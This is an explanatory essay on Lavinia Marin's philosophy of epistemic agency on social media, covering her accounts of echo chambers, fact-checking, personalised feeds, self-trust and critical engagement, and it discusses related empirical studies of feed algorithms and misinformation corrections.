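# Lavinia Marin on epistemic agency in online environments

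## Who Lavinia Marin is and what her work asks

Lavinia Marin is a philosopher of technology and an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. She studies how people form beliefs on social media and how platform design helps or hinders them. Her earlier research was on education, and researchportal.be's *Lavinia Marin* lists a project on the digital university that she pursued in Belgium from 2014 to 2018. By December 2020, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute, she was a postdoctoral researcher working on rethinking critical thinking for online environments. A Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant from the European Union funded two of her central papers, *Sharing (mis) information on social networking sites* (2021) and *How to Do Things with Information Online* (2022). She also takes part in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDIT),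 a Dutch government-funded programme that TU Delft dates from 2020 to 2029. Her second line of work is ethics teaching for engineers, especially how students learn to notice that a situation is a moral one. The ethics network of the Dutch technical universities, 4TU.Ethics and Technology, labels her an alumnus on its undated page *Lavinia Marin*, which most likely refers only to the network. The same page gives her post as assistant professor in Delft, and *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms* (Figueroa, Marin and colleagues, 2026) lists a TU Delft address for her.

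Marin's TU Delft profile, *Dr.ir. Lavinia Marin*, states the question behind her work on social media. Users already have epistemic agency, so "what does it take in terms of design to foster these capacities?" "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and by epistemic agency Marin means acting, and adapting one's behaviour to an environment, to reach goals such as knowledge or understanding. She assumes that users can think and asks what a platform must be like for them to do it there, whereas much public worry about social media assumes that users are gullible and need schooling or protection. For example, a retired nurse who has read drug leaflets critically all her life might scroll past a dubious claim about a vaccine in half a second, then a week later half remember it as something she knows. She still has her skill, so part of the explanation must lie in the platform where she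 saw the claim.

### The approaches she draws on

Social epistemology is the study of how knowledge depends on other people, groups and institutions. Almost everyone, for example, knows their date of birth only from their parents and a certificate. Philosophers call this testimony, and Marin describes it as knowledge that we cannot reach ourselves and get by trusting experts, eyewitnesses or people whose reasoning we respect. Social media carries plenty of testimony. Marin points out that without posts from eyewitnesses in places journalists could not reach, the public would have missed vital news about the events that set off the Arab Spring.

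Virtue epistemology explains good thinking by the thinker's intellectual character or ability. For example, a man who has fallen in love with a used car but still reads the bad reviews shows open-mindedness. Turner (2023), in *Online Echo Chambers, Online Epistemic Bubbles, and Open-Mindedness*, applies this approach to the internet, where it covers both how online settings affect the development of such virtues and how people show them there. Marin counts intellectual virtues among her interests, but her 2022 paper builds on skills instead. Skills are more specific and so easier to analyse, and calling someone skilled implies no moral judgement. Carefulness is a virtue, but tracing a photograph back to its source is a skill, and a propagandist may be excellent at it. Marin does not think she has to choose permanently between the two, since practised skills become habits and habits help to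 build virtues.

Marin draws most on situated cognition, also known as 4E cognition because it holds that thinking is embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. Cooking shows all four. A cook judges by touch when the dough is ready (embodied). She sets out the ingredients in the order she needs them, so she has less to remember (embedded). She uses a timer to keep track of the minutes (extended), and she finds out whether the soup needs salt by tasting and adjusting it (enacted). She cooks worse in a stranger's kitchen, though her brain is the same. Marin applies this to platforms, arguing that what users can do with information matters more, in the end, than what information they are exposed to.

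Two further terms describe the surroundings themselves. The first is "affordance," which Marin takes from the psychologist James Gibson. It means a possibility for action that an environment offers to someone with the skill to perceive and use it. In her example, a door handle affords opening the door, but a person who had never opened one would see only an unremarkable object. Affordances also come in degrees, since a basketball offers an expert throws that a novice could not imagine. On a platform, the "like" button affords much the same click to everybody, while the comment box affords a patient, well-sourced reply to a user who knows the subject.

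A scaffold is a feature of the surroundings that supports or steers a mental process such as emotion or attention. People often scaffold their own minds, for instance by leaving the phone in another room to finish a chapter or playing quiet music after an argument. Marin also treats the rating system on question-and-answer sites as a scaffold, since it lets users with expertise push reliable answers upwards. Scaffolds can also work against the people who rely on them. *Digital Slot Machines* (Voinea, Marin and Vică, 2024) compares social media platforms to casino slot machines.

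When Marin proposes remedies, she often uses value sensitive design, a method for building values into technology. Designers translate an abstract value into a norm, and the norm into a design requirement. For a kitchen stove, the value might be safety, the norm that a toddler must not be able to light the gas, and the requirement a knob that turns only when pressed in. Figueroa and colleagues applied this method to mental well-being, interviewing six experts and holding a focus group with adolescent users. That paper is unusual for Marin, because most of her work on knowledge online is philosophical argument. The 2022 paper, for example, includes a declaration that it is fully theoretical.

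### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Much of the debate that Marin joined concerns closed communities online, and she relies on a distinction that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. An echo chamber actively discredits those voices. Its members share beliefs that include reasons to distrust all outsiders, so they come to depend heavily on approved insiders. Nguyen thinks this strongly resembles cult indoctrination.

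Suppose a woman follows forty fellow cyclists and no delivery drivers. She is in a bubble. She has never heard the drivers' complaint about the new bicycle lane, but nobody hid it from her, and she could hear it in one conversation. Now suppose she joins an echo chamber, a forum for a miracle diet where the regulars tell newcomers that any doctor who objects is paid by the drug companies. When a doctor does object, the objection fits what the regulars told her to expect. This is why, as Nguyen argues, mere exposure to evidence can shatter a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber.

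Nguyen adds that a member of an echo chamber may behave with real intellectual virtue and still go wrong, because the social setting distorts the results. The diligent member of the diet forum checks every claim, but she checks it with the people she has learned to trust. If Nguyen is right, good character alone won't fix the problem. Telling her to be more careful will do little, and someone has to examine the setting, which is where Marin's question begins.

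Marin's vocabulary is looser than Nguyen's, which can confuse readers of both. She describes an "epistemic bubble" in which leaders reinterpret facts by criteria they keep to themselves, to make members dependent and discourage critical thinking. By Nguyen's definitions, this is much closer to an echo chamber.

### The COVID-19 paper of 2020

The program took shape during the pandemic. In February 2020 the World Health Organization was already warning of an "infodemic", an overabundance of accurate and inaccurate information that makes trustworthy guidance hard to find. Marin's (2020) *Three contextual dimensions of information on social media*, published that August, starts from how this excess affects attention. Overloaded users fall back on shortcuts. They trust whatever their friends endorse, or they stop caring about the news. Both are dangerous in a pandemic, because public health measures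 work only if citizens understand what to do.

The platforms had responded mainly by policing content. Marin lists seven measures, including flagging by users, fact-checks by outside organisations, lower visibility for repeat offenders, the deletion of accounts, and links to official health information. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute, whose figures she cites, found that the number of English-language fact-checks rose by more than 900% between January and March 2020. But only 38% of the misinformation in their sample was pure fabrication, while 59% was existing and often true information that had been twisted or moved to a new context. A fact-checker looking for false sentences will have trouble with a true sentence in the wrong context, and has no reason to flag the redundant but accurate posts that made up part of the flood.

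Marin's own explanation is that posts circulate in three kinds of context at once, and that the platforms' measures had overlooked all of them.

She calls the epistemic context weak because people on social media often share information for reasons other than informing anyone. They come to keep in touch and to be entertained, and they pick up news by accident. During the pandemic they were also isolated and frightened for months, and they wanted to make sense of what was happening. A shared understanding among friends seemed to matter more than access to expertise. Officials told people to trust the experts and not to share what they did not understand, which meant doing nothing when they badly wanted to act. Marin writes that this advice "incapacitated them as epistemic agents", a phrase that anticipates her later work.

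The normative context is strong because people on social media often use factual claims to tell others what to do or to judge them. One of her cases is a popular set of Russian-backed stories that portrayed the European Union as powerless against the virus. A fact-checker can show that the EU did coordinate its measures, but the implied comparison with Russia is harder to rebut because the stories never mention Russia.

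The emotional context is strong by design. Clicking "like" is much faster than writing a comment, so the easiest way to respond to any post is with an emotional reaction. Facebook added a new reaction for solidarity during the pandemic. The same buttons appear under both false stories and accurate news. Marin suggests that many users posted about the virus to find out whether their friends felt as they did, and agreement in feeling may have little to do with agreement about the facts.

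Her best case can be read in all three ways. In spring 2020 the engineer Bert Blocken and colleagues circulated an unpublished paper with an animation of droplets trailing behind a coughing runner, and hypothesised that 1.5 metres might not be enough distance. The clip went viral, and people used it to shame runners in their neighbourhoods, though Blocken declined to draw any epidemiological conclusion. In one such post, a man might share the animation and write above it, "And they still run past my door every morning."

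The post does little to spread knowledge. The man who shared it cannot judge the simulation, and his friends did not open the app to learn about aerodynamics, although several of them will now remember that joggers spread the virus. The post contains no command, but it clearly conveys the norm that runners ought to stay away and that those who don't are selfish. He is also expressing his fear and asking, in effect, whether anyone else is frightened, and within minutes a row of angry-face reactions shows him that they are.

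Then a fact-checker attaches a note saying that no journal has reviewed the study. The note is correct, but it addresses only the reading he cared about least. He still thinks runners are selfish, and his friends still agree with him. If the note embarrasses him, he can find another clip. Marin expects users who aim to prescribe and judge to do this when someone flags their material as a hoax. Although she doesn't call fact-checking misguided, she objects that it solves only half the problem and leaves users in a passive role, clicking on whatever the platform has approved.

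This argument is persuasive about the man who posts the clip, but less so about his audience. A note also reaches friends who have nothing against runners and might simply have believed the clip. Marin says little about them, and she does not measure how far the labels changed what anybody believed or shared. She infers from people's likely motives that content measures would "probably be less effective than predicted".

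Her proposed remedies try to engage the user. One is an "emotional alert" under news-like posts with an unusual number of emotionally loaded words. Another is a short survey under doubtful items, with questions about what the post leads readers to believe, what it calls on them to feel, and how strongly they already agreed with it. After answering, readers would see expert sources and could earn a "critical thinker" badge. Oddly, none of the questions covers what the post would have readers do, although the normative context is one of the two she meant the survey to address. She restricts these measures to crises and to posts about the crisis, arguing that social media meets deep emotional needs and that users might abandon a platform with nagging prompts all year round.

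### Main concepts and where they appear

The staff list for Marin's section at Delft (TU Delft, *People*) includes Copeland, Steinert and Roeser. In an Oxford blog post presenting the slot machine paper, Cristina Voinea gives Vică's affiliation as the University of Bucharest.

- Weak epistemic, strong normative and strong emotional contexts: *Three contextual dimensions of information on social media* (2020), Marin alone
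- Rationalistic bias in platform design: *Emotions and Digital Well-Being* (2020), with Sabine Roeser
- Norms for sharing other people's content: *Sharing (mis) information on social networking sites* (2021), Marin alone
- Epistemic agency and epistemic sensitivity: *How to Do Things with Information Online* (2022), Marin alone
- Self-trust and critical engagement, meaning interactions in a community that build its members' self-trust as thinkers: *Self-Trust and Critical Thinking Online* (2022), with Samantha Copeland
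- Affective scaffolds: *Feeling and thinking on social media* (2022), with Steffen Steinert and Sabine Roeser
- Attentional scaffolds: *Digital Slot Machines* (2024), with Cristina Voinea and Constantin Vică
- Missed interactions between users: Marin and Vică, a journal article of 2024
- Epistemic interfaces, the people, institutions or systems through which knowledge leaves one epistemic environment for another or for an outsider: *A Place of very Arduous interfaces* (2024), Marin alone
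- Situated agency and self-transformation: *Becoming oneself online* (2025), Marin alone

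## Epistemic agency as skilled action on a platform

In 2020, Marin complained that official advice had incapacitated people as epistemic agents, but she did not define the term. She does so in *How to Do Things with Information Online* (2022). Philosophers had been explaining online harms one at a time, with separate accounts of echo chambers and emotional design, and only after the harm had occurred. Platforms change their design quickly, often without users noticing. Marin therefore wants a way to judge the whole environment, including platforms whose particular harms nobody has studied yet, though she accepts that one can judge a platform only once people are using it.

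Marin calls an environment epistemic when it shapes how people come to know things and they shape it in turn. Platforms qualify even though most people don't open them to learn things. For example, a woman goes on Facebook to unwind, clicks a friend's link about the politics of climate change, and months later mentions it at dinner because it is all she remembers on the subject. The platform then also affects her guests, including any who don't have accounts.

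### Two definitions of epistemic agency

Epistemic agency in the 2022 sense means adapting one's behaviour to an environment to reach goals such as knowledge. It requires both a goal of this kind and an environment that allows progress towards it. Someone who retweets whatever catches her eye handles plenty of information but has no such goal. Someone who badly wants to know the truth may be unable to make progress because a censor hides the facts. Marin therefore assesses the person and the environment together, and the same platform can be friendly to one user and hostile to another.

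An epistemic agent's main task is to "upgrade" information to knowledge, a term Marin takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Suppose a man reads that the tap water in his street is unsafe. He is only informed at first, and knows it once he can explain why, for example that the water company found bacteria in the main that feeds his street. A plumber might make this connection without effort, while the man has to look at a map. In both cases, the environment must not hinder the upgrade.

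In a footnote to her 2024 paper on epistemic interfaces, Marin follows Reider in defining epistemic agency differently, as the human capacity to decide what one believes and to be responsible for it. If a feed overwhelms the retired nurse with distractions, she has less agency in the 2022 sense because she can't fit her behaviour to her goals, but she may still have the 2024 capacity in full and be answerable for what she ends up believing. The 2022 definition also covers groups and artificial agents, and Marin uses it to demand that users have more agency than the software around them. That comparison makes no sense under the 2024 definition, because only humans have the capacity it describes.

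The 2022 and 2024 definitions fit together best if the later one names a capacity and the earlier one describes what it takes to exercise it. Some tension remains, because the 2024 definition assumes autonomous choices, while the 2022 paper holds that people mostly act on information out of habit. Marin can ease this tension by saying that people are responsible for the habits they build, which she calls their primary duty as epistemic agents. A definition in the chapter *The Internet and Epistemic Agency* comes close to joining the two, since it covers taking responsibility both for one's own mental states and for what one contributes to the epistemic environment.

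Marin chooses skills over virtues because she is interested in how people exercise epistemic agency. People tend to take the easiest route, and skill makes an action easier, so an environment that draws on its users' existing skills will lead them to use those skills more. Skill also shows in how well someone copes with new situations, which matters on platforms that keep changing. But skills don't supply a motive, so the librarian may be excellent at checking sources and still not care enough to do it on a Sunday evening.

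### Why a feed that adapts to its user is a problem

Marin's case against personalisation, meaning software that selects posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention, comes down to four steps:

1. To have epistemic agency, a person must be able to adapt her behaviour to her surroundings in pursuit of her own goals.
2. She can do this only if her surroundings respond in stable ways.
3. A personalised feed changes with each click.
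4. So a personalised feed hinders her epistemic agency.

Marin explains the second step by returning to the basketball. If the ball changed shape with every game, even the expert could never have built her skill. A completely rigid environment would be just as bad, since it would leave her no room to adapt. For the third step, she describes a Facebook user who clicks on a cat video and within minutes has a news feed full of cats.

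The cat example is a problem for the argument, though. Clicking on cats brings more cats, a regular response that anyone could learn quickly. Much of the platform also stays the same, such as the position of the comment box, and the nurse's skill at reading a drug claim works on whichever claim comes next. The changing feed mainly disrupts users' ability to find things and to judge what a selection leaves out. If the nurse sees six posts doubting a vaccine, she can't tell whether such doubts are common or whether the feed is showing them because she lingered on one last night. The third step is most convincing when limited to cases like this, where the feed responds to signals that users don't know they are sending.

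Marin concedes in a footnote that users can learn to fight back, for instance by clicking on things they dislike or browsing privately. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts that shared the same viewing history. In a trial, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. The share fell to 16% for accounts that skipped them and to 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". This last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed without personalisation.

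The researchers then ran 15 trials across cooking, fitness and sports betting. Some accounts rejected the topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again, while others kept rejecting it. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 trials after skipping and in 5 after "Not Interested". TikTok puts that button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it.

These results count against the strongest reading of Marin's argument, that a personalised feed gives users nothing to adapt to, because a persistent user can learn to steer the feed. But the automated accounts pursued their goal more consistently than most people would, and they controlled only the topic of what they were shown. A man who clears betting tips from his feed is probably better off, but he is no better at telling whether a claim is true.

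He also has to notice when steering matters, which Marin illustrates with self-driving cars. In 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died when the car's sensors failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Tesla blamed the driver for taking his hands off the wheel despite a warning. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control of such a system requires, among other things, that at least one person understand the situation and accept moral responsibility for it. They call this the tracing condition. Marin's reading is that the driver had handed his responsibility to the car without understanding its limits.

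She thinks social media users do much the same, because they don't realise that they are responsible for what they take in. The comparison is useful, but a crash makes it obvious that something went wrong, whereas a user who picks up forty half-beliefs in an evening may never learn which were false. This makes the tracing condition harder to meet online than on the road, and gives Marin a good reason to place demands on the platform as well as on the user.

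### Three conditions for a platform

Marin turns those demands into three conditions, the first being that a platform offers a range of skilled actions. Her example is Bob, who sees a misleading Facebook post about vaccine side effects and has the skill to recognise it as false. He can flag it with one click or challenge it in a comment. Marin prefers free input to yes-or-no buttons, and finds that most large platforms already offer some of it. The condition is easy to meet, perhaps too easy, since people can use a comment box to post insults as readily as evidence. A single click can also be a skilled action, since Bob might spend an hour checking the claim before he flags the post.

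Epistemic sensitivity is the ability to notice that a piece of information bears on one's beliefs and deserves a response. Marin models it on moral sensitivity. In her example, you are chatting with a co-worker about yesterday's game when she turns sombre and asks whether to put her senile grandmother in a home. Someone without moral sensitivity misses the change and tells her which option is cheaper. Epistemic sensitivity is a similar gut-level reaction that people train through practice.

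Surroundings can also dull a person's sensitivity. A builder learns not to hear the drills, though ideally she still hears a car horn on the way home. Marin thinks platforms can do little to sharpen users' sensitivity, so she asks only that they not dull it. Seeing too much of anything, whether pictures of genocide or cat videos, will dull it.

Her last condition is that the habits people form on a platform should not undermine the skills they brought to it. A woman may know that humans are changing the climate, but if she never responds when someone denies it, her knowledge has little social effect. Whether she responds depends largely on habit, and infinite scrolling trains her to move past a post that deserves thought before she has considered it. In 2022, Marin argues that platforms leave users free to reflect but train them to move too fast to do so. She addresses this capture of attention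 in her later work on attentional scaffolds.

### Can a platform meet all three at once?

Marin writes that the three conditions are "almost impossible to maximise for simultaneously" on current platforms. She explains that a constantly changing feed prevents adaptation, while fast habits wear away sensitivity. But this describes one failure leading to another. In a trade-off, improving one condition would make another worse, and here the improvements mostly help each other. A user who scrolls more slowly notices more and so has more occasions to use her skills.

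The three conditions conflict to some extent. Habits make actions automatic, so a practised reader may dismiss a dull-looking post that she should have read. Richer ways of replying also give everyone else more to read. Still, a designer could ease both problems. Marin proposes features for all three conditions together, and she blames much of the trouble on the companies' pursuit of engagement. Ranking posts for engagement is a more plausible cause than the conflict between the conditions.

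If so, would platforms lose users by ranking posts differently? In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts on their desktop computers for six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and one inserted news from 95 credible outlets. Across all five, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between partisans fell slightly, but users reported slightly worse experiences.

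Use changed very little, so on this evidence engagement ranking doesn't look commercially necessary. News knowledge did not improve, even among people who received the extra news. That fits Marin's view that exposure matters less than what people can do with information, although an election year full of news from other sources could also explain it. None of the alternatives gave users better tools for replying or slowed their scrolling, so the experiment largely didn't test her three conditions.

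### Twitter in 2022 and X since

Marin tries out the framework on Twitter, drawing on her own observations and other people's research, without collecting user data. She rates the platform neutral on skilled action and habits, and negative on sensitivity.

Twitter users could write careful posts and string them into threads, and some experts did so very well. But a post that nobody commented on disappeared from view within minutes, so most people did better by posting often than by posting carefully. Marin rates Twitter negatively for sensitivity partly because Donald Trump's tweets outraged many readers at first but later drew little reaction, and partly because users aren't held accountable for what they post. A pupil couldn't get away with telling his geography teacher that the world is flat and that she can unsubscribe if she dislikes his opinion, but on Twitter he could. Marin lists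 endless scrolling and retweeting without reading among the habits, but credits Twitter for letting users open a single tweet on its own page. She also blames the phone for some compulsive checking.

The scores are hard to reproduce because she gives no rule for weighing one feature against another. Another reader could give Twitter a negative score using the same list of habits. She also advises that a user with strong skills and firm standards is "perfectly safe" to join, which sounds too confident given her argument that platforms erode skills. She does add that such users should review their experience every few months.

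Her redesign proposals are quite specific:

- For skilled action, a writing window that hides the rest of the page, and ratings for qualities such as insight or use of evidence alongside likes.
- For sensitivity, badges for careful or trustworthy users, and a "serendipity button" that brings up less visible tweets from people the user doesn't follow.
- For habits, a reading window that darkens everything except one tweet, retweets that include a comment by default, and a suggested break after ten tweets.

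Users would also choose which qualities are used to rank their feed. Marin's list of these "informational skills" includes truthfulness and concern for others, which look much more like virtues. She based the framework on skills to avoid moral judgement, but she seems to need moral judgement to say what a good platform should reward.

A platform could change what Marin's proposed badges mean without changing how they look, as Twitter did with its blue check. From 2009, Twitter gave the check to accounts whose identity it had verified, including many journalists with few followers. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could get the same check by paying for a subscription. According to Cardiff University's *An Epistemic Environmentalist Analysis, From Twitter to X* (2025), this left users worse off than if there had been no mark, because people who had learned to trust the check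 kept trusting it. The essay offers no measurements to support its argument, but the mechanism is plausible. The blue check is also a better example of Marin's changing ball than the feed full of cats, because users had built a sensible habit around a stable sign before the owner changed its meaning.

In 2023, under its new owner, X still let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed of posts selected by an algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice for a field experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

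Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, 25.2% of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%). Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions. The researchers attribute this to users continuing to follow the accounts the algorithm led them to, but acknowledge that the two groups may have differed from the start in ways they could not measure.

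Most of these measures are only indirect evidence about agency. People may change their opinions for good or bad reasons, and the survey did not ask them to justify their views or test whether they noticed a doubtful claim. The data on which accounts they followed are closer to Marin's concern. A user who returns to the chronological feed to regain control gets a feed already shaped by her time with the algorithm, which weakens the objection that she can simply opt out. News organisations also supplied only 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one, so a user of the algorithmic feed would have had less reporting at hand for checking a claim. A direct test of the framework would be to ask users, after some weeks on each feed, to explain why something they had read there was true.

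### From using a platform to being changed by it

Other researchers have applied Marin's framework more than they have disputed it, and it seems to have drawn no sustained critique. In *Beyond Tools*, Chen (2025) uses Marin's three conditions to assess two AI systems for teachers. Chen concludes that the systems give too little support to teachers' skilled actions and sensitivity, and may encourage poor long-term habits by putting efficiency first. The analysis shows that the conditions can guide an assessment outside social media, but because it examines the systems' design, it can't show that teachers lose skills. Marin herself came closest to correcting the framework when she wrote in 2024 that the social media ecosystem is hostile only for some users, while others thrive there as epistemic agents.

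People who change are a harder problem for the framework. The 2022 test is whether new habits undermine the skills a user already has, which assumes those skills are worth keeping. Suppose a patient amateur historian joins a political forum and after two years has become a quick, combative poster who finds his old carefulness dull. By this test, the forum has harmed him, but he might reply that he has adapted well and likes who he is now.

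In *Becoming oneself online* (2025), Marin considers the reply that any adaptation is legitimate because we become who we change into. She extends situated agency from what people do in an environment to how they respond when it pressures them to change. Using Havi Carel and Ian Kidd's types of transformative experience, she distinguishes four modes of this "formative agency". She also proposes a test for whether an environment is hostile or helps a person flourish, based partly on how it responds to the person's adaptation. The test draws on enactive theories of cognition, which treat thinking as something people do by interacting with their surroundings.

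To judge the historian's case, then, one would ask both whether he is content and how the forum responds as he changes, for instance whether it leaves him room to change again or rewards him only for continuing in the same direction. Marin applies her taxonomy to self-radicalisation, the acquisition of habits and identities that become rigid. The taxonomy gives her an answer to the satisfied convert, which the 2022 paper lacked, but it also commits her to saying what it is for a person to flourish. She had hoped to avoid that moral question by starting from skills.

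## Critical thinking, self-trust, emotion and attention

In *Self-Trust and Critical Thinking Online*, Marin and Samantha Copeland accept that critical thinking helps people who meet false claims online, but they doubt that it can free someone from a closed community unless other people first help that person to trust their own judgement. Thinking more critically is the usual advice, given by the Council of the European Union in 2016 and supported by many philosophers and psychologists. Marin has a reason to favour it, since she complained that fact-checking leaves users passive.

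They start from the standard definition of critical thinking as self-directed and self-correcting. If this is right, anyone with the basic skills who keeps examining the claims around her should eventually run into contradictions and reason her way out, even if she grew up among people who believed nonsense. But people learn their standards for what counts as a good reason from parents, teachers and friends, so they have to depend on others before they can think independently.

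Suppose a new mother with little training in critical thinking joins an anti-vaccine group. The members urge her to be critical, which they say means finding out who is behind an article and ignoring it if the source is a company or a public institution. She applies this rule conscientiously, and the harder she tries to be critical, the more good evidence she rejects. The member of Nguyen's diet forum checked claims with the wrong people, but this mother has a deeper problem, because the group taught her how to check claims in the first place. To correct her mistake, she would have to question the rule as well as the articles.

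Marin and Copeland think social media makes this more likely, because people pick up standards in groups they joined for other reasons. A parent-teacher association meeting in a classroom lasts an hour and follows an agenda. On WhatsApp the same parents can talk all week, and someone who joined to hear about the school trip may end up learning about vaccine safety.

The argument shows that critical thinking learned inside a bubble may fail to expose the bubble, but not that it must. For example, the mother's rule also applies to an influencer who warns her about vaccines and sells vitamins. If she notices this, she can use the group's own standard to criticise it, but she will need to trust her judgement when everyone around her disagrees.

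### Self-trust and critical engagement

Marin and Copeland turn to feminist bioethics to explain where this confidence comes from. Carolyn McLeod and Susan Sherwin wrote in 2000 about patients from oppressed groups, who get few chances to make choices that others respect. To decide about her own treatment, a patient must trust her ability to choose well, her ability to act on her choice, and the judgements behind it. Other people can give her chances to practise deciding, and their confidence in her is itself part of her self-trust. On this relational view of autonomy, her capacity to decide for herself depends on how others treat her.

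Marin and Copeland see a parallel in echo chambers, where a few authorities do the judging and everyone else gets little practice at it. The parallel is imperfect because forum members can close the app, whereas an oppressed patient can't leave her society. Many forum members also seem to have too much confidence rather than too little.

The philosopher Karen Jones addresses overconfidence by treating intellectual self-trust as optimism about one's competence in a particular domain. That optimism is appropriate only if it matches the competence. An electrician can rightly trust her judgment about a fuse box and distrust it about a rash, so self-trust includes knowing when to rely on someone else.

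Marin and Copeland reserve the term "critical engagement" for interactions that foster members' self-trust. They prefer it to "critical thinking" because they care more about what users do in front of each other than about how they think. Someone who asks for reasons in public can help others even if she reaches the wrong conclusion.

For example, a father posts in a parents' group that fever medicine makes children ill for longer. One member answers that she has read a hundred studies and he should take her word for it. Another asks where he read this, and they go through the article together. Only the second reply leaves him better able to judge the next claim. Marin and Copeland consider a community good if exchanges like the second give members enough self-trust that they "could autonomously choose to exit or stay".

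Nobody has to leave their bubble. Marin and Copeland think that everyone lives in one, because people can't see what they are ignorant of, and that a person may reasonably stay in a bubble if she knows its limits. This makes the test hard to apply, because members might stay out of contentment or fear. The test also measures freedom rather than truth, so a group could pass it while most members believed something false.

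### Do sceptical communities pass?

Marin and Copeland argue that suspicion gives members of anti-science communities only "a false aura of criticality", though these members often pride themselves on thinking for themselves. They believe the members mostly repeat the group's arguments and would struggle to give their own reasons if asked. Marin and Copeland call justifying one's beliefs to others the "litmus test" of critical thinking.

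This is a fair reply to people who repeat slogans. But some sceptics spend years on their own research and can out-argue most visitors to the forum, while many people with true beliefs can't defend them. A vaccinated office worker who is asked how the measles vaccine works may say only that his doctor recommended it, and so do worse on the litmus test than the forum's best debater.

Jones's condition works better here. The debater has no training in immunology, so his confidence exceeds his competence, whereas the office worker recognizes how little he knows and relies on someone with training. But Marin and Copeland's definition requires only that a community foster self-trust, and a flattering echo chamber may foster a lot of it. They need to add that the self-trust must be appropriate.

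They also need a way for members to find out how competent they are. The debater judges himself an expert by standards he learned on the forum. Birdwatchers who post their identifications soon learn from clearer photographs how often they are wrong, but members of a vaccine forum rarely get such feedback. So besides good relations among members, a community needs regular contact with outside evidence or expertise that can prove them wrong.

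Marin and Copeland offer two hopeful cases, which they call anecdotal. In the first, Daryl Davis, a Black American musician, talked with members of the Ku Klux Klan. The philosopher Heather Battaly points out that Davis did not enter these conversations to revise his own beliefs. Marin and Copeland admire how he treated the Klansmen as people who could reason and let them discover their own contradictions. In the second case, described by the philosopher Lee McIntyre, a climate change denier changed his mind by reading and spending time with people who treated him with warmth and respect.

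People tell such stories because they ended well, so we can't learn from them how often similar conversations fail. Davis was also an outsider, whereas critical engagement is supposed to happen among a community's own members.

### Experiments on prompts and corrections

Marin and Copeland cite two experiments from 2019 that bear on whether users can help each other. In the first, Jonas Colliander showed people a fake news article with comments from other users or a disclaimer from the platform. He found that the disclaimer did less than critical comments to lower people's opinion of the article and their intention to share it. Marin and Copeland report that users responded to critical comments but ignored the disclaimer, which is a stronger claim than Colliander's finding.

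The second experiment tested whether a short prompt could make people more critical. In *Priming critical thinking*, Lutzke, Drummond and colleagues showed each of 2,750 American adults one Facebook post about climate change, either real or fake. About half the participants believed that humans cause climate change, and the rest doubted it or were unsure. Before seeing the post, one group read four questions to ask of any news item, such as whether they recognised the news organisation and whether the post was politically motivated. A second group read the questions and also rated how important each one was, and a control group saw no questions.

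Both versions made people less likely to trust, like or share the fake posts, without making them trust real news less. The researchers had expected merely reading the questions to do nothing. The effects were small. Where the questions significantly changed responses to the fake posts, they accounted for between 0.6% and 1.9% of the variation that other measured factors left unexplained.

Climate doubters who recognised Breitbart or Natural News as the source of a fake post were more likely to trust it, which supports Marin and Copeland's worry about learned standards. Asking themselves whether they recognise the news organisation may therefore mislead doubters further, because they have already learned to trust the wrong sources.

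The effect of such prompts may also be unreliable. In a 2020 study, people who first rated the accuracy of an unrelated headline became more than twice as discerning about which COVID-19 news they would share. Other researchers who repeated the test at first found no significant change, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A ‘Nudge’ May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*.

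Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues tested corrections by peers more recently in *The Power of the Crowd* (2025). They showed people in Germany, Italy and the UK true and false news posts, some with comments that disputed them. The study had more than 10,000 participants and covered 47 topics, according to the University of Exeter's *Social media comments can act as “quick warning signals” against misinformation*. Correct comments made false posts seem less accurate, but mistaken comments did the same to true posts. The effects of corrections were small but consistent across countries.

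Users influence each other, as Marin and Copeland say, but apparently not by making each other better thinkers. Stöckel and colleagues found that people responded to the most recent thing they had read rather than reasoning systematically about it. This is more consistent with a quick cue than with the unhurried exchange about fever medicine.

*Effect of Conformity on Perceived Trustworthiness of News in Social Media* reports another experiment, which is more directly related to self-trust. People conformed to the majority's view of an article at a rate of 58%, and they conformed more when they were less confident in their own judgement. This supports the idea that self-trust helps people resist a group. But self-trust would also help them resist a group that was right, which is another reason to insist on Jones's condition.

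People who post misleading claims may also respond to their peers. On X, users can write notes that appear publicly beside someone else's post. According to beSpacific's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, researchers including Huaxia Rui of the University of Rochester found that showing these notes led some people to delete their posts. They might have done so because they were persuaded or embarrassed, and only persuasion would be critical engagement. To test the account properly, researchers would have to follow whole communities for months and measure whether members became better at judging what they know.

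### Virtues in the user or in the community

The philosopher Richard Heersmink puts more emphasis on the individual. In *A Virtue Epistemology of the Internet* (2018), he asks how a person should exercise nine intellectual virtues, including curiosity, humility and carefulness, when using the internet, especially search engines. He wants schools and universities to teach these virtues. His approach suits search engines, where one person reads a list of results, better than it suits the anti-vaccine group, because the mother is already being careful by her own standards.

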